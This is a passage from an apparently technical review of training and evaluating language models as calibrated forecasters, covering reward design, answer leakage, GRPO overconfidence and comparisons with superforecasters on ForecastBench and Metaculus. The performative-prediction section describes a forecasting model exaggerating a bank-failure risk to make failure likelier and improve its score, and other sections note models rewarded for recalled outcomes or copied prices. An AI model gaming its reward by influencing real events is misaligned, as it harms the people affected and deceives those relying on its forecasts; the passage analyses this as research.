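| Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT before RLCR | mathematics | eight other sets | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | mathematics | code | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | code | mathematics | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

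Calibration carries over in part to unfamiliar kinds of question. AUROC rose in every row, so the models' stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A lower ECE alone would be weak evidence, because an overconfident model can improve it by stating lower numbers for everything. The remaining errors are large. The HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on the others.

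The evidence on supervised training is mixed. ConfTuner lowered Llama's average ECE on four other datasets from 0.226 to 0.125, and Li and colleagues also report better AUROCs on those datasets. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered ECE on the eight other datasets from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence was lower overall, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

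Calibration seems to transfer better from code to mathematics than from mathematics to code. On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.170 after training on code, close to the 0.159 it had after training on mathematics. On code, its ECE was 0.228 after training on mathematics, much higher than the 0.075 it had after training on code. CREDO trained on code had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, lower than RLCR's after either kind of training.

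Averages over many test sets can hide differences between them. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it states 85% to 100% for almost everything, and every method got about 90% of those questions right. Damani and colleagues also tested a version of their mathematics model that had a supervised warm-up before RLCR. On other subjects, it had the lowest ECE of their mathematics-trained models, 0.18, but only 43.8% of its answers were right. It often worked out the right answer and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% but also raised the ECE to 0.21.

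A developer using such a model on a new subject therefore needs to check it against answers from that subject marked right or wrong. A few hundred would be enough to fit a simple recalibration map, but raising an AUROC of 0.60 might take further training on the subject.

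## Training on how real events turned out

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem in seconds, but nobody can check a forecast of next year's election until the election takes place. Developers can avoid this wait by training a model on events that have already happened but took place after its earlier training ended, because its weights contain no information about how they turned out.

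### Replaying the news

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on thousands of questions drawn from the news. One of them asks whether the Trump administration will announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The procedure for this question is:

1. A program writes the question using only news from before a cutoff date, here 15 January 2026, and specifies what counts as a yes.
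2. The model reads the question and summaries of news articles from before the cutoff.
3. The model makes several attempts (eight in this experiment), each with its own reasoning and probability.
4. A separate program, the resolver, reads articles from after the cutoff and records whether the event happened. It does not see the forecasts.
5. A proper scoring rule gives each forecast a reward, and a version of GRPO makes attempts that beat the group's average more likely.

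With the negative Brier score as the reward, a 20% forecast that the administration will suspend the tariffs earns −0.04 if it keeps them and −0.64 if it suspends them. Nobody grades the model's reasoning or provides the correct probability.

The model also learns to adjust its estimates for the resolver's mistakes. If the resolver records the wrong outcome for 5% of questions, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving a probability of about 94% to an event that is really 99% likely.

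### How the answers leak

The method fails if the model has access to the outcome. Xu and colleagues distinguish parametric leakage, where the model's weights already contain the outcome, from feature leakage, where the evidence includes information from after the forecast date. In both cases, training rewards the model for recognising answers, which makes it overconfident when the outcome is unknown.

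Parametric leakage is hard to rule out when a developer doesn't publish a model's knowledge cutoff. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, asked the Qwen3 models for their cutoff, and the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. The researchers tested only on events from May 2025 onwards, after the models' release. However, their training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, so the model may have known some of those answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, avoided this risk by training only on events after their model's release.

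Feature leakage can occur even when a search is limited by date. A news site may update an article after the event but keep the original date, and a search engine may rank articles by what later turned out to matter. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. The gap also helps prevent leakage when newspapers report an event late.

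A question can reveal its own answer. Chandak and colleagues had a model write each question from the article that reported the outcome. More than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer, although the instructions prohibited this. They had a second model rewrite the revealing passages, then used a text search to remove the questions that still contained the answer. A model they trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions forecast worse than it had before training.

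A less obvious leak comes from selecting resolved questions. If a developer collects them in 2026, a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can be included only if the event has already happened, so a model could learn that distant deadlines mean yes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to find test questions whose news articles contained information from after the forecast date, and removed them.

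### A small model and a prediction market

In that 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 machine-written questions. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

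The table shows the results of the larger experiment. ReMax compares each reward with a learned baseline, and the modified GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

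Training improved both accuracy and calibration. The ReMax ensemble was significantly better than o1, a much larger model from 2024, but the modified GRPO model's lead over o1 was not significant. ReMax scored 0.199 when trained on only the original 10,000 questions. Adding questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

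The market was far more accurate than any of the models, perhaps partly because traders knew more than the headlines revealed. The models' forecasts may still have contained information that the market price did not reflect. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the ReMax ensemble made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. But the simulation assumes that a trader could always trade within a cent of the last price, which may not be true in a market with few participants.

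### OpenForecaster

Prediction markets supply relatively few questions, and most have yes-or-no answers. Chandak and colleagues wanted more questions, with answers that were harder to guess, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They had a language model write 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. The researchers then chose one question per article, fixed questions that gave away their answers, and removed those with numerical answers. The remaining 52,183 questions make up OpenForesight, the dataset that Sarfati and colleagues used to train their probes.

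A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 questions from which the researchers had removed only the leaks. Some errors probably remain, since Qwen3-32B gave the recorded answer to only 95% of the questions when it could read the source article.

The model names an outcome and states the probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues first used RLCR's reward, and the trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero about 40% of the time. On hard questions, RLCR rewards a guess little more than "Unknown", which earns zero. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average. Adding another point for a right answer raises that average to 0.0525 without affecting the incentive for honesty, because the point does not depend on the stated probability. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 4%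 of the time, its accuracy improved, and its Brier score was as good as before.

The final model, OpenForecaster 8B, is a trained version of Qwen3-8B. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times its size. Training improved its calibration on these questions and on SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which test existing knowledge.

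The benefits may not carry over when the model has to find its own evidence. Ye and colleagues used the OpenForecaster method to train GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that could search a news archive. Its Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo. Tool calls per forecast fell from 12.4 to 8.3. Ye and colleagues think that training on articles someone else had selected led the model to gather less evidence. They were comparing OpenForecaster with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

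### Learning to search as well as forecast

The AlphaBet method trains the model to search, read and forecast in a single process. The model forecasts each event on several dates, using only articles available by each date. When the event resolves, every forecast receives a score. This produced 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events.

Training with several forecast dates per event lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events in Forecast-Dojo. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6%. Training with one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. The advantage of several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). But the extra forecasts add no new outcomes. The trained model was still less accurate than the crowd.

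Ye and colleagues divide the model's shortfall into an information gap, from failing to find relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, from turning that evidence into the wrong probability. To see which gap had shrunk, they took the articles the model found before and after training and gave them to several models that could not search. All forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the untrained and trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version did better by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from better use of the evidence. The trained version also did better by 0.035 with no articles, so part of the gain reflects better default probabilities.

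### Five rewards for the same model

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper scoring rule matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with each of five rewards, using the same starting model, data and number of steps. They then tested the models on 965 other questions, with forecast horizons from 7 to 90 days.

Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rewards come from the beta family, whose members weight errors differently across the probability scale. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

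| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Log score | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | −0.559 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | −0.519 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | −0.527 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | −0.522 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | −0.554 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

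All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly, but the ranking of the best ones is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the log and Brier rewards, the log reward had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). Average AUROC was the same. The log reward had the lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), but its three runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063.

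Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training and whose proprietary software generated the questions. They therefore have an interest in showing that the training works, but a less obvious one in which reward performs best. The experiment used one model and one set of news questions, and the researchers did not tune the settings separately for each reward.

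### Why proper rules can teach different things

All five rewards are highest on average when the model states the true probability q. They differ in how strongly they push a wrong forecast p towards it. For each rule, the slope of the expected reward is

w(p) · (q − p)

The slope is zero only when p = q, which is why all five are proper. The weight w(p) determines where on the scale the push is strong:

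| Reward | Weight w(p) | Push at 5%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/[p(1 − p)] | 5.3 |
| Brier | 2 | 1 |
| Spherical | 1/[p² + (1 − p)²]^1.5 | 0.41 |
| Beta(2,8) | 72p(1 − p)⁷ | 8.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 51,480p⁷(1 − p)⁷ | 0.00001 |

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, these differences would not matter. In 200 training steps, however, the model mostly learns to correct forecasts where the reward for doing so is large. Beta(8,8) gives almost no extra reward for correcting a forecast of 5% that should be 10%. This probably explains the high ECE with that reward, because 73% of the training questions resolved no and many forecasts should therefore be near 0%. The model's limited capacity also matters, because the same weights produce every forecast and improving one kind can worsen another.

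The slopes do not obviously explain why the Beta(8,8) model wrote seven times as much as the spherical one. The longer replies also used more computing power, so the five runs were not equal in every respect.

### Bias, information and noise

Models with similar Brier scores can make different kinds of error. Suppose three forecasters each score 0.04 worse than they could:

- Anna says 70% for events that have a 50% chance. Her error is bias, and a recalibration map could remove it.
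- Ben says 30% or 70% at random for events that have a 50% chance. His error is noise, and averaging many of his forecasts would remove it.
- Carla says 50% for every event, although available evidence would separate those with a 30% chance from those with a 70% chance. She lacks information, and neither remedy would help.

The bias-information-noise (BIN) decomposition estimates how much each kind of error contributes to the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores. Ville Satopää, who co-wrote the study, introduced it with colleagues in 2021. In Murphy's decomposition, Anna's bias and Ben's noise would both add to the reliability term, and only Carla's ignorance would reduce resolution. BIN separates all three by assuming that a normally distributed signal lies behind each forecast, so its estimates depend on that assumption.

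The table shows how much each component improved the score, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. Negative numbers mean the component got worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

For most rewards, the largest gain came from reducing bias, which a recalibration map might have achieved without training the model. The Brier reward added more information than the log reward but reduced noise less. The same difference appeared across the three repeated runs, though not in their AUROC scores. Extra information raises AUROC and extra noise lowers it, so the two effects can cancel.

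Turtel and colleagues suggest choosing a reward based on how the forecasts will be used. Extra information may be especially valuable for ranking cases, while a model with little bias but more noise may do well when several forecasts are combined. Their results give only modest support to the idea that noisier models gain more from combining forecasts. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0038 with the Brier reward and 0.0026 with the log reward, as one would expect, but by only 0.0030 with the Beta(8,8) reward, which produced the noisiest model. Some of what BIN measures as noise, such as a reaction to an irrelevant news story, is probably the same in every attempt, so combining attempts cannot remove it.

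### How dividing rewards creates overconfidence

When the reward is a proper score, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can encourage overconfidence. Take events with a 70% chance and a group of two forecasts, 70% and 90%. With the Brier score, the advantages of the 90% forecast are:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
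| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without division, the large penalty for a confident error outweighs the more frequent small gains, so training favours 70%. With division, training rewards whichever forecast came closer to the outcome, regardless of the margin. The 90% forecast comes closer 70% of the time, so training favours it even though 70% is correct. Selecting forecasts that beat the crowd can teach overconfidence in a similar way.

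Ye and colleagues derive the general effect for large groups. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ_k be the spread of the group's rewards if that outcome happens. Leaving out a small constant, training then pushes forecasts towards probabilities proportional to

q_k / σ_k

instead of q_k. When forecasts cluster around 70%, Brier rewards vary less if the event happens than if it does not, in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7. The odds of the new target are therefore (0.7/0.3)/(0.3/0.7) = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target moves to about 93%, and so on towards 100%. With more than two outcomes, the division can also make a distribution too flat or shift probability between outcomes.

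*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for yes-or-no outcomes and finds that removing the division leaves the training signal approximately unbiased. Experiments support this. In the 2025 Polymarket study, 39.3% of forecasts after standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts can be right, but the model sometimes gave 0% to events that were merely unlikely. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division and found that the division worsened both the Brier and log scores, mostly by harming calibration, while accuracy hardly changed.

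Answer confidence has the same problem when all attempts in a group give the same answer, because they are either all correct or all wrong.

### The limits of one outcome per question

Removing the division corrects the average signal, but each outcome is still very noisy. In the example above, the overconfident forecast earns the higher reward on seven questions out of ten, so the model needs many similar questions to learn that 70% is better. Some events have few close parallels. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US presidential elections, which take place every four years. It suggests relying more on market prices when similar events are scarce and more on outcomes when they are plentiful, the same trade-off as with expert judgements.

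The probabilities of rare events are especially hard to learn. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a model that estimates 0.1% has an expected Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one that estimates 1%. The expected log score differs by more, 0.014, but the lower estimate scores worse only when the event happens, about one time in a hundred, and scores slightly better the rest of the time.

Training on the same question twice can also lead to extreme forecasts, because the model may remember the outcome the second time, and the best forecast is then 0% or 100%. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues found that repetition caused severe overfitting, so they used each question only once. A model that remembers the outcome can also write a plausible argument for it, and the reward then reinforces both the argument and the forecast.

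Lee and colleagues argue that models can earn rewards from extreme forecasts without sound reasoning. With an undistorted proper score, however, unjustified extreme forecasts on unfamiliar questions lose more than they gain on average. The reward still depends only on the final probability, so poor reasoning that happens to reach a good probability gets the same reward as good reasoning. Lee and colleagues propose having another model grade the reasoning, or adding related questions, such as asking who will lead the polls in October as well as who will win the election.

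Developers can replay only events from after the model's knowledge ends, and they lose much of that material whenever they switch to a newer model. Waiting also remains a problem for long-range forecasts, because a question about 2035 has no outcome until it resolves. Lee and colleagues suggest using a later market price in place of the outcome, since the price is available sooner. It is also a less noisy label. Suppose an event has a 70% chance today, and news over the next year will move a well-calibrated market to either 50% or 90%, with equal probability. The later price has a variance of 0.04 around today's probability, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. If the market is biased, however, the model will learn the bias.

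Lee and colleagues also propose training on older events that models have memorized poorly, or on invented news reports in which a known event turned out differently. Invented reports would provide unlimited material, but their outcomes would reflect another model's assumptions about how the world works. Lee and colleagues leave open whether training on poorly memorized events improves forecasts of real future events.

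### Forecasts that change the outcome

All of this assumes that a forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to McCarthy, who stated it explicitly in a 1956 paper. The assumption can fail when many people see a forecast and act on it. Researchers call forecasts that affect the event performative.

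Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability p that a bank will fail this month. Depositors withdraw money when the number is high, so the actual chance of failure is

0.3 + 0.6p

A forecast of 0% leads to a 30% chance of the event, and a forecast of 50% leads to a 60% chance. Only a forecast of 75% matches the resulting chance, since 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point.

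The model can improve its expected score by exaggerating the risk, which also makes the bank more likely to fail. If it forecasts 75%, the actual chance of failure is also 75%, and the expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If it forecasts 100%, the chance of failure rises to 90% and the expected score falls to 0.10 (lower is better). With the log score, the best forecast is about 95%, when the actual chance is 87%.

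When a forecast p affects the probability q of the event, the usual proof that honest forecasts minimize the expected Brier score fails. The expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the proof assumes that the forecaster can't change q. If q depends on p, the forecaster can improve the expected score by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in the paper's model.

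Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes, and they set bounds on the error. For yes-or-no events, if the forecast has only a limited influence, some scoring rules make the best forecast come as close as desired to a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it produces. No scoring rule can guarantee this for more than two outcomes. Another solution is to score each forecast against the probability it produces, treating that probability as given. A forecaster who cannot improve the score this way is at a fixed point.

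Training on past events avoids the incentive to manipulate outcomes, because they were settled before the model made its forecasts. Published forecasts can still be inaccurate, because publishing them can change the outcome. If the model learned from similar banks that the risk is 30% without a public forecast, publishing 30% would raise the risk to 48%. A developer who then trained the model on the results of its published forecasts would bring the incentive back, since the model could get more reward by influencing events. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an open problem.

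## Testing model forecasts against events and skilled humans

The cleanest test of event forecasts uses questions whose outcomes are not yet known, because the model's weights and search results cannot contain the answers. Developers also cannot choose the questions, prompt or recalibration map after seeing which choice makes the model look good. Several organisations now run such tests continuously, some with skilled human forecasters for comparison. These tests mostly report accuracy, so a high rank alone does not show that a system is well calibrated.

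### Live tests and backtests

Live tests are slow because every score has to wait for events to resolve, and systems tested at different times answer different questions (*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, 2026). A backtest uses events that have already resolved and hides the outcomes from the model as far as possible. It gives scores immediately and can put the same questions to every system, but it is open to the leaks described in the previous section. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not have the same effect as the model not knowing it. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know.

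Metaculus distrusts claims of parity with top forecasters that come from backtests. In one backtest of 177 past questions, a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. But the model scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling, a correction the researchers did not apply to the crowd, and an informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result. Metaculus finds the AIA Forecaster more credible. Its score was close to the superforecasters' on ForecastBench questions, but this was also a backtest, and 1.65% of its search results leaked later information.

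Success on past questions sometimes carries over to live ones. Foresight-32B, a model trained on past events, later took first place for sports on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. Success did not carry over for a prompt that Metaculus tuned to bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to those of its human community. The tuned prompt came closer than the ordinary one, but in a live tournament it earned 2.76 points per question, while the ordinary prompt earned 4.71.

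### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known live comparison of models with superforecasters. Half of each round's 500 questions are market questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other platforms. Templates generate the other half from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The organisers assemble each round ten days before forecasts are due and show participants the market prices from that day.

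Because entrants answer different questions at different times, raw Brier scores would reward anyone who happened to get an easy round. The benchmark therefore subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, this is the squared error of the market price m on the day forecasts are due:

adjusted score = (p − Y)² − (m − Y)²

A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose one entrant scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and another scores 0.14 on questions where the market scored 0.15. The first has the better Brier score, but the second has the better adjusted score (−0.01 against +0.01). In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

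The published leaderboard converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, called the Brier Index. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's public code and gives the formula for market questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

where C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. A forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50, and a perfect one gets 100.

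C changes as questions resolve, so index values from different dates are not comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, and the best AI system was at 76.6. Undoing the conversion shows that the best AI score went from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better, a much larger change than the index's rise of less than a point.

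### The parity finding of July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines forecasts from several models. The one-sided p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

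Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about unusual events, whereas data questions favour programs that can quickly look up long records. On a preliminary leaderboard for data questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, up from one shortly before.

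A p-value of 0.41 means that the test did not detect a difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. In Dominus's August figures for market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. Because the two answered entirely different questions, the margin of error for this gap of 0.005 must include the uncertainty in both scores, which makes it about 0.024 either way. That is large relative to the market's own Brier score of 0.077, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either side.

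The institute gave similar warnings in its announcement. It said that the confidence intervals overlap a great deal and are better evidence of parity than of AI superiority, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from human forecasts made in 2024.

### A human baseline from 2024

Thirty-nine superforecasters supplied the human forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their data questions and 57 of their market questions had resolved. The two categories count equally, so half of the human score depends on the 57 market questions.

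Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied to the announcement a week later. The firm sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its objections can be checked. It argues that the benchmark compares improving models with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and the firm cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. A team with time to update might well have been more accurate.

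The baseline also favors the humans because it uses the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than an individual member's forecast. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compares this median with a single model. The objection is weaker for Cassi, which also combines several forecasts.

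Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. But a question that a sports database can settle afterwards can still be hard to forecast. More broadly, the firm says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, which is a good reason not to assume that the parity finding extends to such work.

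The comparison could also be biased if the 2024 questions suited humans better or worse than later ones. Dominus found that the average entrant does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so the mix of questions matters. Adjusting for this mix moved the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This adjustment does not test whether market prices have become more accurate since 2024. If they have, Cassi had a harder standard to beat than the superforecasters did.

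The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and the results do not appear to be public yet. Good Judgment expects the round to bring the comparison up to date but not to fix its design. It would prefer an open contest in which forecasters continuously update their forecasts and answer questions from real decision makers.

### Copying the market price

A program that submits a market's price as its forecast has the same calibration, AUROC and Brier score as the market, but anyone who can already see the price learns nothing from its forecasts.

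Good Judgment raised this problem because GPT-4.5's forecasts in an earlier ForecastBench round had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had seen. The benchmark's organisers ran their own baseline models, which do not search the news, on identical questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, the median index was 51.5 without the price, little better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

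Dominus next tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Among 527 entries, a few will look good by luck, so a single stand-out would need a p-value below about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017.

Dominus argues that these two p-values should be read without the correction because other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute chose it for its high rank, which was based on many of the same outcomes.

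The headline that no entrant beat the price it had been shown is also slightly too strong, because the test used the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843). Against the older price, every entry would do better by about 0.008, so fewer than 442 would lose and the leaders' advantage would grow. Dominus explains the difference between the two prices and uses the older one for a simpler count, in which 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than an entry that copied that price. The institute told Dominus that it scores against the newer price because tournament systems could look it up with their tools.

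A model's forecast can closely match the market price without copying it, since two good forecasters with the same evidence should agree. The human participants also saw the price, and one superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

### Testing for added information

A forecaster can lose to the market and still know something the market does not. Take 200 questions that the market prices at 60%. A model says 75% for half of them, of which 66 happen, and 45% for the other half, of which 54 happen. The Brier scores are:

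| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price, 60% throughout | 0.240 |
| Model, 75% or 45% | 0.2445 |
| Corrected combination, 66% or 54% | 0.2364 |

The model is miscalibrated by nine points and less accurate than the market price, so on a leaderboard it would rank below a model that copies the price. But it distinguishes between events that the market prices the same, and combining its forecasts with the price is more accurate than using the price alone. The copying model can't provide this improvement because its forecasts are identical to the price.

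The general test fits a formula on past questions that combines the market price m with the model's forecast f:

g = σ(a + b · logit(m) + c · logit(f))

The analyst then checks on new questions whether g has a better Brier score than the price alone. Before this comparison, the analyst should recalibrate the price with its own map. Otherwise the model may get credit for correcting a bias that a simple map could have removed. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) similarly measures the average question-by-question improvement over crowd and statistical forecasts that have already been recalibrated. However, its model forecasts are retrospective, and its safeguards cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the outcomes.

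Hiding the market price gives a more direct test, and ForecastBench publishes a separate leaderboard for entries that did not receive it. This works poorly for agents that can search the web, which may find the price themselves. Good Judgment describes a backtest in which the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions from November 2024. The AI matched the market, but according to its explanation for one meeting it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so the match is no evidence of independent knowledge. The backtest is also weak evidence of the superforecasters' skill. Before the September 2025 cut, they gave a probability of 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but an overconfident forecaster would have given the same answer, and the backtest covers few rate decisions because it spans less than two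 years.

Betting also tests whether a forecast adds information to the market price, because a trader profits only by disagreeing with the price in the right direction. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had made 6% since June on $100,000 by betting where its AI thought Kalshi's prices were wrong. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Because that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, it is weak evidence of how a typical bot performs.

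### Bots against professional forecasters

In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus avoids the copying problem by hiding the human forecasts from the bots. It selects ten "Pros" for their records on the site, and they answer a random sample of the questions that the bots answer. Metaculus forms a bot team from the ten bots that do best on other questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

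For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores, or 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to the actual outcome. The figures through spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935.

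| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1%. Good Judgment's reply cites Metaculus as finding that the Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true of the results available at the time but is no longer true.

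The Pros may still be slightly ahead. In spring they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and the average was close only because the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on numerical questions (+3.47) than on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Metaculus's software also rejects the worst numerical forecasts, which spares some bots a heavy penalty.

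The spring interval implies that the score on a single question varies by about 18 points. Detecting a true lead of 1.25 points at two standard errors would therefore take about 840 shared questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that is nearly three years, and the bots will have changed many times by then.

Individuals are easier to tell apart than teams, but comparing them is noisier. Nine of the ten Pros scored above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding bots to the team stops helping beyond a point. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

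### The Metaculus Cup and the meaning of a rank

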